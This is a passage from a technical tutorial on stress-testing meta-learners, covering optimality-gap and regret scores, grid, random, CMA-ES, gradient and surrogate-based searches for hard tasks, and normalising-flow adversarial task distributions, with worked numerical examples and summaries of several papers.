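Every baseline's expected loss is at least as high as the conditional entropy, so subtracting a baseline's loss from the learner's gives a lower bound on the true gap. If the learner's loss is 0.55, the best baseline's loss is 0.42 and the entropy is 0.30, the estimated gap is 0.13 and the true gap is 0.25. Adding a baseline with a loss of 0.35 raises the estimate to 0.20. As Peroni and colleagues point out, more baselines can only tighten the bound.

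A positive estimate shows that the learner has room to improve, because another method did better with the same support rows. An estimate of zero or less is inconclusive. If all the baselines had losses of 0.60, the estimate would be −0.05, but the true gap would still be 0.25. A search guided by this estimate will therefore miss tasks that the right method could solve but on which the learner and every baseline fail. If the baselines are based on decision trees, the search will tend to find tables that suit decision trees.

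For each setting of the generator, seven baselines are fitted to 20 tables, which makes 140 fits. With enough processors running in parallel, these take seconds. After several rounds of training, the original TabPFN is added to the baselines so that the search can find tables on which the new version has become worse.

The estimated gap can be too high because the procedure picks the best baseline for each table after seeing the query losses. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a table has one query row and its label is a fair coin flip. One baseline predicts 90% heads and another predicts 90% tails, so one of them will have a loss of 0.105 whichever way the coin lands. A learner that correctly predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693, so its estimated gap is 0.588, although its true gap is zero. The problem shrinks as the number of query rows grows. A tester can avoid it by choosing the baseline on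 half of the query rows and measuring the gap on the other half.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) calls the two comparisons ex-ante and ex-post regret. Ex-ante regret compares a policy with the best policy for the distribution as a whole, while ex-post regret compares it with the best decision for each outcome. Only ex-ante regret removes noise. In predicting a coin flip, for example, someone who already knows the result can always achieve a loss of zero, so subtracting that loss leaves the noise in ex-post regret.

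### Regret in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has the same problem with impossible tasks. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), an adversary places obstacles in a maze that an agent has to cross. An adversary trained only to minimise the agent's reward is rewarded for walling off the goal. The paper's method, PAIRED, adds a second agent that attempts the same mazes. The adversary maximises the second agent's reward minus the first agent's, which is zero when the goal is unreachable because both agents fail.

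They prove that if outcomes divide clearly into success and failure, and some policy succeeds in every maze where success is possible, then minimising the worst regret will select a policy that does so too. Minimising the worst loss does not guarantee this, because a single impossible maze makes every policy's worst case a failure.

PAIRED's estimate of regret has a bias like the one in the coin example, because it subtracts the first agent's average reward over several attempts from the second agent's best. If both agents make four attempts and succeed half the time, with a reward of 1 for success, the expected difference is about 0.44, although they are equally good. Dennis and colleagues found that this estimate gave the adversary a less noisy signal, which matters for training, but comparing averages is safer for reporting how badly a learner does.

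*Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) applies regret to meta-learning. Its method, AdMRL, looks for the task with the largest *sub-optimality gap*, which is the best possible reward minus the learner's reward after adaptation. To estimate the best possible reward, the researchers train further on the task until the policy is nearly optimal. This is a more demanding comparison than a baseline with the same support set, because the nearly optimal policy has had more experience of the task.

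In one test by Lin and colleagues, a simulated ant has to run at a given velocity. The gap between the best possible reward and the reward earned by PEARL, an existing meta-learner, was larger at high velocities. PEARL's raw rewards showed the same pattern, but they caution that raw rewards could mislead because the best possible reward differs from task to task. They also mention dividing the best possible reward by the learner's reward as an alternative to taking the difference.

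### How much of a sine curve's difficulty is scale

Differences and ratios can give quite different answers for sine curves. A flat line at zero has a mean squared error of a²/2 on a curve of amplitude a, averaged over phases, because the square of a sine averages one half. At a = 5 that is 12.5 and at a = 0.1 it is 0.005. If amplitudes are uniform between 0.1 and 5, the average is:

(1/4.9) × ∫ a²/2 da = (5³ − 0.1³)/(6 × 4.9) ≈ 4.25

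A predictor that ignores its support set thus has a loss 2,500 times as high on the largest curves as on the smallest. An adversary that maximises raw loss would favour large amplitudes even against this predictor, so we can learn little from that preference alone about which tasks are hard for a meta-learner.

On the example curve, the two-weight learner's loss of 0.45 was 23% of the flat line's 1.95. Both losses grow with the square of the amplitude, so this percentage is the same at every amplitude, and the learner's extra loss on large curves is entirely due to scale. For a neural network, the percentage may vary with amplitude. For example, the network might have a loss of 0.5 at amplitude 5, which is 4% of the flat line's loss, and 0.05 at amplitude 0.5, which is 40%.

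The optimality gap does not correct for scale. Every curve in the family has the form u sin x + v cos x, so two noise-free points determine u and v unless their x values differ by a multiple of π. In the earlier example, the point at x = 0 gives v = −1.68, and the point at x = 2 then gives u = 1.08. Five noise-free points almost always determine the curve, so the lowest achievable loss is zero and the gap equals the raw loss. This assumes a method that uses the fact that the curves are sines. A baseline that fits a general-purpose smooth curve to the five points could have a high loss, which would make the estimated gap too small.

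Whether to divide by the flat line's loss is a separate decision that depends on the use. If the curve is a voltage and any error above one volt damages the equipment, the absolute error matters and large amplitudes are more dangerous. If the tester wants to know whether the learner has learned the shape of the curve, the ratio is more informative. But the ratio can make trivial errors look serious. At amplitude 0.1, for example, a loss of 0.01 is twice the flat line's.

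Noise makes the ratio harder to interpret. Suppose the heights in both the support and query sets have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. On a curve of amplitude 0.5, the flat line has an expected loss of 0.375, of which 0.25 comes from noise in the query points. Fitting u and v by least squares to support points at the same five positions as before gives a loss of about 0.373. A learner that predicts a flat line has a ratio of 1, so it appears to have learned nothing, but least squares would do hardly any better. At amplitude 5, the flat line's loss rises to 12.75, while the least-squares loss is still about 0.373.

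### Choosing a score

| What the tester wants to know | Score |
|---|---|
| How bad the result can be on any allowed task | Maximum raw loss |
| A loss that nine tasks in ten stay within | VaR at α = 0.9 |
| The highest mean loss if no task becomes more than ten times as common | CVaR at α = 0.9 |
| Where a better learner could help most | Optimality gap, with several strong baselines |
| Whether the learner does worse on large curves for reasons other than their size | Loss divided by the flat line's loss |

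A tester can also take the maximum or tail average of the gap, but must first subtract the lowest achievable loss on each task from the loss on that task. Suppose the lowest achievable loss is 5.7 on the task with a loss of 6.0 and zero on the other nine. The task with a loss of 3.0 then has the largest gap, and the tail average at α = 0.8 falls from 4.5 for the loss to 2.25 for the gap.

Raw loss still matters to the people who use the learner, because an unavoidable error can do as much harm as an avoidable one. If the loss is high but the gap against strong baselines is small, a different learner will probably not help much, and collecting more or better support examples is more promising.

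## Searching for the worst individual tasks

Once the tester has a set of allowed tasks and a score, finding the worst task is a search problem. An unlucky support set can make an easy task look hard, so it is better to average each task's score over several support sets. Even then, the tester should re-test the tasks the search finds.

### Grids and random draws

In a grid search, the tester picks evenly spaced values of each task parameter and tries every combination. For sine curves, 50 amplitudes and 32 phases make 1,600 tasks. A heat map of their losses shows where the worst task is and how far the region of high loss around it extends.

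The number of tasks in a grid grows very quickly with the number of parameters. Lin and colleagues tested families of robot tasks with two parameters on a 6 × 6 grid and a family with three on a 4 × 4 × 3 grid. Another family had 18 parameters. A grid with six values of each would contain about 100 trillion tasks, and even two values of each would make 262,144, so they instead drew 20 test tasks at random from the boundary of the allowed range.

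A grid can also miss a large failure region that lies between its points. In Lin and colleagues' ant test, for example, the two components of the target velocity each range from −3 to 3. If a 6 × 6 grid reaches the edges of this square, its points are 1.2 apart, and a circle with a radius of just under 0.85 fits between four of them. That circle covers about 6% of the tasks. A second grid, shifted by half a step, would have a point inside it.

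With random sampling, the tester draws tasks from the base distribution and keeps the worst. If failures make up a share p of the tasks, n draws miss all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, 1,000 draws miss every failure 37% of the time, and 3,000 draws about 5%. This probability doesn't depend on the number of task parameters, which is the main advantage over a grid.

By the same formula, a tester who sees no failures in n random draws can be 95% confident that failures make up less than about 3/n of the tasks. Random draws are also the right data for a tail average because, unlike tasks that an optimiser has picked for being hard, they follow the base distribution.

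Random sampling doesn't use earlier results to choose the next task. If the loss is 3 at one amplitude and 4 at a slightly larger one, an even larger amplitude is worth trying, but the next random draw is just as likely to land anywhere else.

### Black-box optimisers

A black-box optimiser uses the losses so far to choose the next tasks. It needs no access to the learner's weights or gradients. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is a widely used one, and it works as follows:

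1. Start with a normal distribution over the task parameters. Its mean is the current best guess, and its covariance matrix sets how wide it is in each direction.
2. Draw a batch of tasks from it and measure the learner's loss on each.
3. Rank the tasks by loss and keep the hardest ones, for example the top half.
4. Move the mean to a weighted average of the tasks kept.
5. Widen the distribution in the directions in which those tasks lay far from the old mean, and narrow it in the others.
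6. Repeat from step 2 until the losses stop rising, then restart from somewhere else.

The two-weight learner from the first section gives a simple example. With fixed phase and support positions, its loss is 0.1125a², so the worst amplitude is 5. Suppose the search starts with a mean amplitude of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and draws these six tasks:

| Amplitude | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
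|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.30 | 1.89 |

The three hardest tasks have amplitudes of 2.8, 3.4 and 4.1, so with equal weights the new mean is 3.43. Their spread around the old mean of 2.5 gives a new standard deviation of 1.07. Their spread around the new mean would give only 0.53, and the search would start to converge long before it reached 5. Using the old mean keeps the distribution wide in the direction the search is moving. The full algorithm also smooths the updates to the mean and standard deviation over several rounds.

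With two or more parameters, the distribution can also tilt. If curves are hardest when the amplitude is large and the phase is small, the tasks kept will lie along a sloping line, and so will the next batch. This requires a full covariance matrix, which has 3 separate entries for two parameters but 2,415 for 69. Small batches provide too little data to estimate that many entries, so a tester may have to use a diagonal matrix, which doesn't allow the distribution to tilt.

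CMA-ES needs the loss to rise gradually towards the failure. If the learner fails only inside a tiny region and does equally well everywhere around it, the ranking in step 3 can't guide the search towards that region until a draw lands inside it. The search can also stop at a local peak. For example, with phases from 0 to π, the two-weight learner does equally badly near both ends, and a single run will usually report only one of them.

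### Procedural Adversarial Learning

The most careful recent protocol for this kind of search is Procedural Adversarial Learning, which Nugent and Deng published in November 2026. It tests vision models that do not adapt, so its error rates do not carry over to meta-learners. But in both cases the tester is looking for the generator setting with the highest error.

There are four generators. In Normals, the network estimates which way each point of a curved surface faces, and the error is an angle. In Chair-Simple and Chair-Full, it marks the pixels that belong to a chair. In Pose, it locates a person's joints. For each generator, Nugent and Deng trained 25 networks, using five training methods with five random seeds each. They then ran six searches against every network, with a million pictures per search:

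| Search | How it chooses the next pictures | Networks (of 100) for which it found the worst picture |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | draws from a normal distribution that moves towards hard pictures | 45 |
| Differential evolution | adds the difference between two earlier candidates to a third | 23 |
| TuRBO | fits a statistical model to earlier results and searches near the best one | 17 |
| Genetic algorithm | recombines and mutates hard pictures | 15 |
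| DIRECT-L | divides the space into boxes and tries their centres | 0 |
| Random sampling | ignores earlier results | 0 |

Random sampling found much smaller errors than CMA-ES. On Normals, for networks trained on random pictures with the Muon optimiser, the worst error found was 8.2° on average with a million random draws and 43.4° with CMA-ES. By the 3/n rule, pictures as bad as 43.4° probably make up less than three in a million of the generator's range. DIRECT-L, which searches by dividing the parameter range into boxes, did even worse than random sampling, at 3.1°. Normals has 25 parameters, and dividing the range of each into three makes about 850 billion boxes.

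No single optimiser was enough. CMA-ES found the worst picture for 24 of the 25 Chair-Full networks but for none of the Pose networks. The paper's own training method, Simple-PAT, uses CMA-ES to choose training pictures. For Chair-Simple networks trained this way, CMA-ES found a worst loss of only 0.07, while random sampling found 0.38 and TuRBO found 1.71. Training had presumably removed the failures that CMA-ES finds easily, so testing with CMA-ES alone would have made these networks look nearly flawless.

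Nugent and Deng recommend CMA-ES, differential evolution and the genetic algorithm for a test that uses less compute. For 87 of the 100 networks, these three came within 5% of the result from all six search methods, but they missed the large Chair-Simple failures that only TuRBO found.

#### Checking the search itself

After the searches, Nugent and Deng tested each network on the worst pictures found against the other 24. This pools 150 million queries per generator with almost no extra computation. It also checks the search, because if the search against one network had found its worst picture, no picture found against another network could give a higher loss. For the Simple-PAT networks on Chair-Full, however, pooling raised the average worst loss from 0.55 to 0.87, so the individual searches had missed harder pictures. A tester with several meta-learners can run the same check by exchanging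 hard tasks between them.

The gap was much larger in an early version of Chair-Simple. In that version, each object's colour depended on a scrambled combination of its other parameters, so moving a chair slightly also changed its colour unpredictably. Searches against the Simple-PAT networks found an average worst loss of 1.13, and pooling raised it to 3.11. In the final version, where colour has its own smooth control, the figures were 1.77 and 2.16. The unpredictable colour changes had hidden failures from the search without making the networks safer.

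A weak search can also hide differences between networks. Nugent and Deng therefore treat each combination of optimiser and budget as a separate attack. They define an attack's strength as the worst error it finds in the baseline networks, which were trained on random pictures with Muon, and plot each training method's worst error against that strength. A method whose error grows as fast as the baseline's has a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.08 to 0.45 for Simple-PAT and 0.70 to 1.02 for two methods that give hard pictures more weight. Under weak attacks, the methods looked much the same on three of the four generators.

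Even the strongest attack cannot prove that it has found the true maximum. Nugent and Deng prove that random sampling, DIRECT-L and TuRBO with restarts will eventually approach it, provided the loss varies continuously within each of a finite number of regions. But however many queries are made, a network could do perfectly on every picture tried and still fail badly in a small region between them. They therefore report an "evaluation worst case", the worst error found by a fixed procedure that is the same for every network. To check that the search budget was large enough, they tracked the ratio of Simple-PAT's worst error to the next-best method's, which changed by less than 1% over the last quarter of the search.

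#### What the search found

Simple-PAT runs 16 small CMA-ES searches during training. Of the 256 pictures in each batch, 224 come from these searches and 32 are random. Every 40 steps, the method replaces the least useful quarter of the searches, judged by the errors they find and their distance from the other searches. On Normals, the most heavily sampled 0.1% of the parameter space got 176 times as many pictures as it would have under random sampling.

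The two reweighting methods can only emphasise pictures that a random batch already contains. One trains on the worst 5% of each batch (a tail average), and the other, tilted training, gives each picture a weight that grows exponentially with its loss. These are the average worst errors after pooling:

| Generator | Random pictures (Muon) | Better of the two reweighting methods | Simple-PAT |
|---|---|---|---|
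| Normals | 43.4° | 37.4° | 27° |
| Chair-Simple (cross-entropy) | 4.78 | 3.21 | 2.16 |
| Chair-Full (cross-entropy) | 2.50 | 2.23 | 0.87 |
| Pose | 742 mm | 691 mm | 389 mm |

Simple-PAT reduced the worst error by a factor of 2.11 compared with random pictures and 1.75 compared with the strongest alternative (geometric means over the four generators). Error on typical pictures increased by a small amount. In Pose, for example, the median rose from 16 mm to 27 mm.

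Nugent and Deng compared methods with the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the ranking of the seeds. With five seeds per method, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0079, reached when all five seeds of one method beat all five of the other. Simple-PAT reached that minimum in 13 of 16 comparisons. The other three, all on Normals, were not significant (p = 0.056, 0.15 and 0.15). Four of the Simple-PAT seeds had worst errors between 19.1° and 28.3°, but the fifth had 44.3°.

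They then repeated the Normals experiment with 15 seeds. The mean worst error was again 27°, and Simple-PAT now beat every alternative with a p-value of 0.002 or less. Two of the 15 seeds still had worst errors above 40°. Other Simple-PAT networks had a mean error of only 15.7° on the pictures where those two failed, so the pictures were hard mainly for the seeds that failed on them. A simulation showed that the original test had been too small. If the alternatives' worst errors were 1.5 times Simple-PAT's, five seeds would detect the difference only 33% of the time, ten seeds 69% and 15 seeds 84%. Worst-case scores vary a lot between training runs, so a comparison of meta-learners with three or five seeds is also likely to miss real differences.

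The searches also found severe failures in large public models that had never trained on these generators. SAM 3D Body, which estimates body pose, had a median error of 68 mm, but a search with 100,000 pictures found one where its error was more than a metre.

A meta-learning test on this scale would often take too long. The slowest of the four generators produces 320 pictures a second, so a million pictures take less than an hour to make, and each needs only one pass through the network. A meta-learner has to adapt to a separate task for each query. If scoring a task takes one second, a million queries take 11 and a half days, and the six searches together take ten weeks. The remaining methods are meant to find hard tasks with fewer evaluations.

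### Following the gradient

If the loss changes smoothly with the task parameters, the tester can compute its slope and change the parameters in the direction that increases the loss. For the two-weight learner, the slope with respect to amplitude a is 0.225a. Starting at an amplitude of 2 with a step size of 2, the search moves to 2.9 and then 4.2. The next step would exceed the limit of 5, so the search stops there. Each step needs one evaluation and one gradient, however many parameters there are.

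Gradient search does not work on task parameters that have no gradient, such as the number of columns in a table. It also climbs to the nearest peak, so it needs several starting points. For a learner that adapts in thousands of steps, computing the gradient means tracing the task parameter's effect through every step.

Lin and colleagues' AdMRL avoids this last problem. The tasks differ only in what earns a reward, so the learner builds one model of how the robot's body moves and uses it for all of them. For a new task, it trains a policy inside this model, without moving the robot itself (which is also simulated here). The adversary then looks for the task with the largest sub-optimality gap.

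Let R(w, ψ) be the real reward that a policy with weights w earns on a task with parameter ψ. Let w* be the best policy in reality and ŵ the best policy according to the learner's model. The sub-optimality gap is R(w*, ψ) − R(ŵ, ψ), and its slope is:

∂R/∂ψ at w* − ∂R/∂ψ at ŵ − (dŵ/dψ) × ∂R/∂w at ŵ

The first two terms describe how the rewards change with the task if both policies stay fixed. To estimate them, Lin and colleagues run the two policies and differentiate the reward formula. The last term accounts for the change in the learner's policy when the task changes. There is no such term for w* because w* already maximizes R, so a small change in that policy makes no difference.

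The hard part is dŵ/dψ, since ŵ is the result of a long training run. But ŵ maximises the reward in the learner's model, R̂, so the slope of R̂ with respect to w is zero there. When ψ changes, ŵ must move in such a way that the slope stays zero. This condition (the implicit function theorem) gives:

dŵ/dψ = −(∂²R̂/∂w²)⁻¹ × ∂²R̂/∂w∂ψ

The formula depends only on the final policy, so there is no need to trace the training steps.

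The formula gives the correct slope in a simple example with one weight. Suppose the real reward is −(w − 3ψ)² and the learner's model of it is −(w − 2ψ)². Then w* = 3ψ and ŵ = 2ψ, so the gap is ψ² and its slope should be 2ψ. In the formula, the second derivatives of R̂ are −2 and 4, which gives dŵ/dψ = 2. The three terms are then 0, −6ψ and 2 × 2ψ = 4ψ, and subtracting the second and third from the first gives 0 + 6ψ − 4ψ = 2ψ. Without the last term, the slope would be 6ψ, three times the correct value.

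For a real policy, ∂²R̂/∂w² is a matrix with thousands of rows, too large to invert. Lin and colleagues use the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of this matrix with vectors, and estimate those products from sampled runs. This adds almost no computation to training the policy, but it assumes that training has reached the optimum, that this optimum is unique, and that the reward formula is known and differentiable.

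AdMRL alternates between training on the current task and moving that task one step in the direction that makes it harder, and it repeats this for 10 or 20 tasks. It soon reached the edges of the allowed range, where the hardest tasks were. Lin and colleagues compared it with versions that trained in the same way on 20 random tasks. Those versions did well near the centre of the 6 × 6 grid but badly at the edges. AdMRL had a smaller worst gap, and it also did better on velocities up to 5 after training only on velocities up to 3.

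AdMRL needed 0.4 or 0.8 million samples, against 2.5 million for PEARL and 80 million for MAML, and earned higher average rewards than either. But it was given the reward formula for each new task, which PEARL and MAML cannot use, so the comparison with random task selection is fairer. The worst-case evidence is also weaker than it looks, especially for the family with 18 parameters. If a tenth of all tasks fall in a failure region, a random sample of 20 tasks has a 12% chance of missing that region entirely.

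### Predicting which tasks are hard

It takes less computation to train a small model, often called a surrogate, that predicts the loss from the task parameters. The tester can then screen thousands of tasks and evaluate only those with the highest predicted loss. TuRBO is one search method that uses surrogates. In meta-learning, researchers have mostly used them to choose training tasks.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, describe a method that first appeared in 2025. Training produces a loss for every task in each batch anyway, and the method, MPTS, makes use of these losses:

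1. Update the predictor with the latest task parameters and losses.
2. Draw a pool of candidate tasks larger than the next batch.
3. Predict a mean loss and a standard deviation for each candidate.
4. Add the two together, with chosen weights, and train on the tasks with the highest totals.

The standard deviation favours tasks whose predicted loss is more uncertain. If the mean and standard deviation have equal weights, a task with a predicted loss of 2.5 ± 0.8 scores 3.3 and ranks above one with 3.0 ± 0.2, which scores 3.2.

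When MAML was trained on sine curves, the correlation between predicted and actual losses declined during training but stayed between 0.4 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that the selected tasks become too similar for the predictor to learn much from them. The correlation was measured only on the tasks that MPTS selected, and it would probably be higher over the whole family. MPTS increased training time by 14%. The direct alternative, which evaluates twice as many tasks and trains on the harder half, increased it by 50% and reached similar losses on the hardest tasks.

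Results improved at first as the pool grew, but they got worse with a pool eight times the size of the batch, because training concentrated on too small a part of the task family. Selecting tasks by uncertainty alone, without the predicted mean, also made the results worse.

Wang and colleagues can describe a few-shot image classification task by the output of a text encoder, so MPTS does not need hand-made task parameters. On six image collections, MPTS raised accuracy on the hardest tenth of tasks by 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points over ordinary training, with 1% more running time. The direct alternative took 33% more time and improved accuracy less.

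#### When the ranking changes

A learner changes while it trains, so yesterday's hard task may be easy today. Suppose task A has a loss of 2.0 and task B a loss of 1.8, and a training step on A brings its loss down to 1.6 while B stays where it was. A predictor that was exactly right about the old weights will now rank the two tasks in the wrong order. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, show that such flips happen during training, and prove a bound on the resulting error. With probability at least 1 − δ:

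average |predicted loss − loss after the next update| ≤ √(fit error) + LηG

The fit error reflects how well the predictor can learn the current losses from a single batch. The other term, LηG, bounds how much one update can change a task's loss. Each update moves the weights by at most ηG, where η is the learning rate and G is the largest gradient, and the loss changes by at most L per unit of movement. A larger batch reduces the fit error but does not change LηG.

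The bound is more useful for explaining the error than for predicting its size. One part of the fit error is 2M²√(ln(2/δ)/(2B)), where M is the largest possible loss and B is the number of tasks in the batch. For 20 tasks with losses between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, this part alone brings the bound to 0.78, close to the largest possible error.

The remedy is to train the predictor on the next update's losses instead of the current ones. It receives the latest batch of tasks and losses as context, much as a CNP receives a support set, and predicts what the loss on another task will be after the update. Past training supplies the examples, because each batch serves as context for the one that followed it. Wen and colleagues use the last three such pairs and give the older ones slightly less weight. The error bound becomes:

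ε + (β/2)η²G²

Here β limits how fast the gradient can change, and ε is the predictor's error in forecasting the change to first order. If L, G and β are all 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, the lag term falls from 0.01 to 0.00005. The smaller lag term helps only if ε is also small, which the proof assumes but does not show. If the predictor fails to learn how losses are changing, ε includes the old error.

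In experiments, the look-ahead predictor ranked tasks more accurately than MPTS throughout training, on sine curves and on simulated robots. The trained learners also did better on hard tasks. This table gives the average reward on the hardest tenth of tasks (higher is better):

| Environment | Random tasks | MPTS | Look-ahead predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVel | −209.9 | −184.0 | −180.2 |
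| Walker2dVel | −34.2 | −27.9 | −1.5 |
| ReacherPos | −31.1 | −33.2 | −27.8 |
| LunarLander | 185.5 | 251.8 | 265.8 |
| ErgoReacher | 70.1 | 75.7 | 78.3 |

The first three learners use MAML, and the last two do not adapt. The gain over MPTS is large on Walker2dVel, but on HalfCheetahVel it is smaller than the standard error of either result. On ReacherPos, a method that evaluates extra tasks directly did slightly better, at −26.5. Wen and colleagues also gave MPTS the same three-batch history without the look-ahead, and it still did worse than their predictor, so the extra data does not explain the gain. They expect their predictor to be less reliable when updates are abrupt, when rewards are very noisy, or in parts of the task family that recent batches did not cover.

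A frozen learner under test does not have this lag. Its learning rate is zero, so LηG is zero, and a loss measured at the start of the search is still correct at the end. The tester can therefore train the predictor on every evaluation so far without forecasting any change. Prediction errors also do less harm, because the tester evaluates the selected tasks before reporting them, so a task wrongly ranked as hard wastes only one evaluation.

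Screening tasks with a predictor can greatly reduce the number of evaluations needed to find failures. Suppose failures again make up 0.1% of the tasks, and the tester trains a predictor on 1,000 random tasks and uses it to screen 100,000 more. About 100 of those are failures. If the predictor ranks half of them in its top 1,000, evaluating those 1,000 will find about 50 failures, whereas another 1,000 random draws would find one on average. But 37% of the time, the original 1,000 tasks contain no failures. The predictor can then find the failure region only if losses rise as tasks get closer to it, as CMA-ES and gradient search also require. If losses don't rise nearby, the tester can only draw more random tasks.

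## Learning a distribution of hard tasks

The search methods above return individual tasks. They don't show how far the hard region around a task extends, and collecting 500 hard tasks for a test set would take many searches. With an *adversarial task distribution*, which gives hard tasks more probability than the base distribution does, a tester can map where the probability has increased and draw as many new tasks as needed. Peroni and colleagues also used a distribution when they retrained TabPFN because, they warn, training on a single worst setting could make a model overfit to one region.

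Wang and colleagues (2025) learn the distribution with a *normalising flow*, which they train together with a version of MAML called AR-MAML. A tester can apply the same method to a learner with frozen weights, which is simpler because only the flow changes.

### Reshaping the base distribution

A normalising flow moves each task drawn from the base distribution p₀ to a new point in the space of task parameters. The mapping is invertible, so no two tasks move to the same point. Tasks become more common where the flow squeezes them together and rarer where it spreads them out.

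Suppose amplitudes are uniform between 0 and 5, with a density of 0.2. A flow stretches the lower half (0 to 2.5) to cover 0 to 4, and squeezes the upper half into 4 to 5. Stretching by a factor of 1.6 lowers the density to 0.125, and squeezing by a factor of 0.4 raises it to 0.5. Half of the tasks now have an amplitude above 4, compared with a fifth before.

With two or more parameters, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives gives the factor by which the flow changes areas or volumes. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, explain how to chain several simple steps g₁, …, g_M and multiply their determinants. In logarithms, the density of a generated task τ is:

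ln p_φ(τ) = ln p₀(τ⁰) − Σ ln |det ∂gᵢ/∂τⁱ⁻¹|

Here φ stands for the flow's parameters, τ⁰ is the base task that the flow transforms into τ, and τⁱ is the task after step i. Wang and colleagues chose a flow largely because it gives this density exactly, which most other adversarial generators do not.

They use two steps of a basic type called a planar flow. Kong and Chaudhuri (2020), in *The Expressive Power of a Class of Normalizing Flow Models*, write it as:

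g(z) = z + u h(wᵀz + b), with determinant 1 + uᵀw h′(wᵀz + b)

Each step moves points in the direction u, by an amount that depends on their position along w. Wang and colleagues use a leaky ReLU for h, which has one slope below zero and another above it. The determinant of each step therefore takes only two values, one on each side of a straight line. With two steps and a uniform base distribution, the learned density can have at most four regions of constant density. A final step rescales the tasks to the allowed range.

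### Moving the flow towards hard tasks

The adversary adjusts φ to maximise:

E over p_φ [L(τ)] − λ KL(p₀ ‖ p_φ)

L(τ) is the learner's query loss after adapting to task τ. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ sets the price of moving the learned distribution away from the base distribution. Since p₀ is fixed, the adversary can equally well maximise:

E over p_φ [L(τ)] + λ E over p₀ [ln p_φ(τ)]

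Changing φ changes which tasks the flow generates, so the adversary cannot simply average the gradients of their losses. The score-function method, also known as REINFORCE, uses the fact that ∇p_φ = p_φ ∇ln p_φ. This gives:

∇ E over p_φ [L(τ)] = E over p_φ [L(τ) ∇ln p_φ(τ)]

The right-hand side uses only the values of the losses, so the tester doesn't need the gradient of the loss with respect to the task parameters, which gradient search requires.

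The estimate is noisy, however. If all losses are positive, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled task, including the easy ones, and favors hard tasks only because they have larger weights. Wang and colleagues reduce the noise by subtracting the batch's mean loss V from each loss. This does not change the average direction of the update, because ∇ln p_φ has mean zero over tasks sampled from the flow.

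For example, suppose a fifth of the tasks have a loss of 2.4 and the rest have a loss of 0.4. About a third of batches of five tasks contain no hard task. Without the baseline, such a batch would make easy tasks more probable because their loss is above zero. The baseline prevents this by subtracting the batch's mean loss from each loss, which leaves zero for every task, so the losses don't change the flow.

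For a frozen learner, the whole procedure is:

1. Draw K tasks from the base distribution and pass them through the flow, so that each τₖ⁰ becomes τₖ.
2. Let the learner adapt to each τₖ and record its query loss Lₖ.
3. Compute the mean loss V.
4. Update the flow with step size γ: φ ← φ + (γ/K) Σ [ (Lₖ − V) ∇ln p_φ(τₖ) + λ ∇ln p_φ(τₖ⁰) ]
5. Repeat until the distribution settles.

The part with Lₖ − V raises the density near tasks with above-average losses and lowers it near the others. The part with λ raises the density at the base tasks, which pulls the flow back towards p₀. AR-MAML also updates the learner's weights between updates to the flow.

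### Three ways to weight hard tasks

The ideal solution is easiest to see for a finite list of tasks, if the adversary can give each one any probability it likes. Let task i have base share pᵢ, loss Lᵢ and new share qᵢ. The adversary maximises Σ qᵢLᵢ + λ Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, and the new shares must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one task to another makes no difference, so the derivative is the same for every task:

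Lᵢ + λpᵢ/qᵢ = ν

Solving for qᵢ gives:

qᵢ = λpᵢ/(ν − Lᵢ)

The constant ν must be larger than every loss, or some shares would be negative. As ν rises from the largest loss, the sum of the shares falls steadily from infinity towards zero, so exactly one value of ν makes the sum equal 1.

The same problem arises in programs that play board games, where a search shifts probability towards moves with high expected reward. Frankston and Howard (2026) derive this formula in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* and find the constant ν with Newton's method. For three tasks with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, equal base shares and λ = 0.3, their method starts at ν = 1.100 and moves to 1.127, 1.135 and 1.136. The shares are then 0.1/0.936, 0.1/0.636 and 0.1/0.136, or about 0.11, 0.16 and 0.74.

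Reversing the divergence to KL(p_φ ‖ p₀) makes the shares proportional to pᵢ exp(ηLᵢ) instead, with η = 1/λ, as in Peroni and colleagues' adversary for tables. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) compares the two formulas and describes them as slightly different. The third rule is CVaR's all-or-nothing weighting. At α = 0.5, no task can have more than twice its base share, so the hardest of the three tasks gets two thirds and the next hardest gets the remaining third.

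| Rule | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.5 | Loss 1.0 | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| KL(p₀ ‖ p_φ), λ = 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| KL(p_φ ‖ p₀), η = 2 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The rules differ more when one loss is extreme. If the hardest task's loss rises from 1.0 to 3.0, the easiest task's share is 3.4% under Wang and colleagues' penalty and 0.4% under the exponential rule. CVaR's shares stay the same, because they depend only on the order of the losses. Wang and colleagues' penalty, KL(p₀ ‖ p_φ), becomes infinite if the adversary drops a base task, so easy tasks always keep some probability. Under this penalty, a task's share falls by at most a factor of 1 + (largest loss − its own loss)/λ.

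However, KL(p₀ ‖ p_φ) does little to keep the adversary from tasks that the base distribution leaves out. Suppose a fourth task has a loss of 2.0 and a base probability of zero. The exponential rule and CVaR keep it at zero, but the ideal solution for Wang and colleagues' penalty gives it 78% of the probability. Their adversary cannot go outside the allowed range, so this matters mainly for tasks inside the range that are very rare in the base distribution. If a tester chose the base distribution because it reflects real use, the exponential rule or CVaR is safer.

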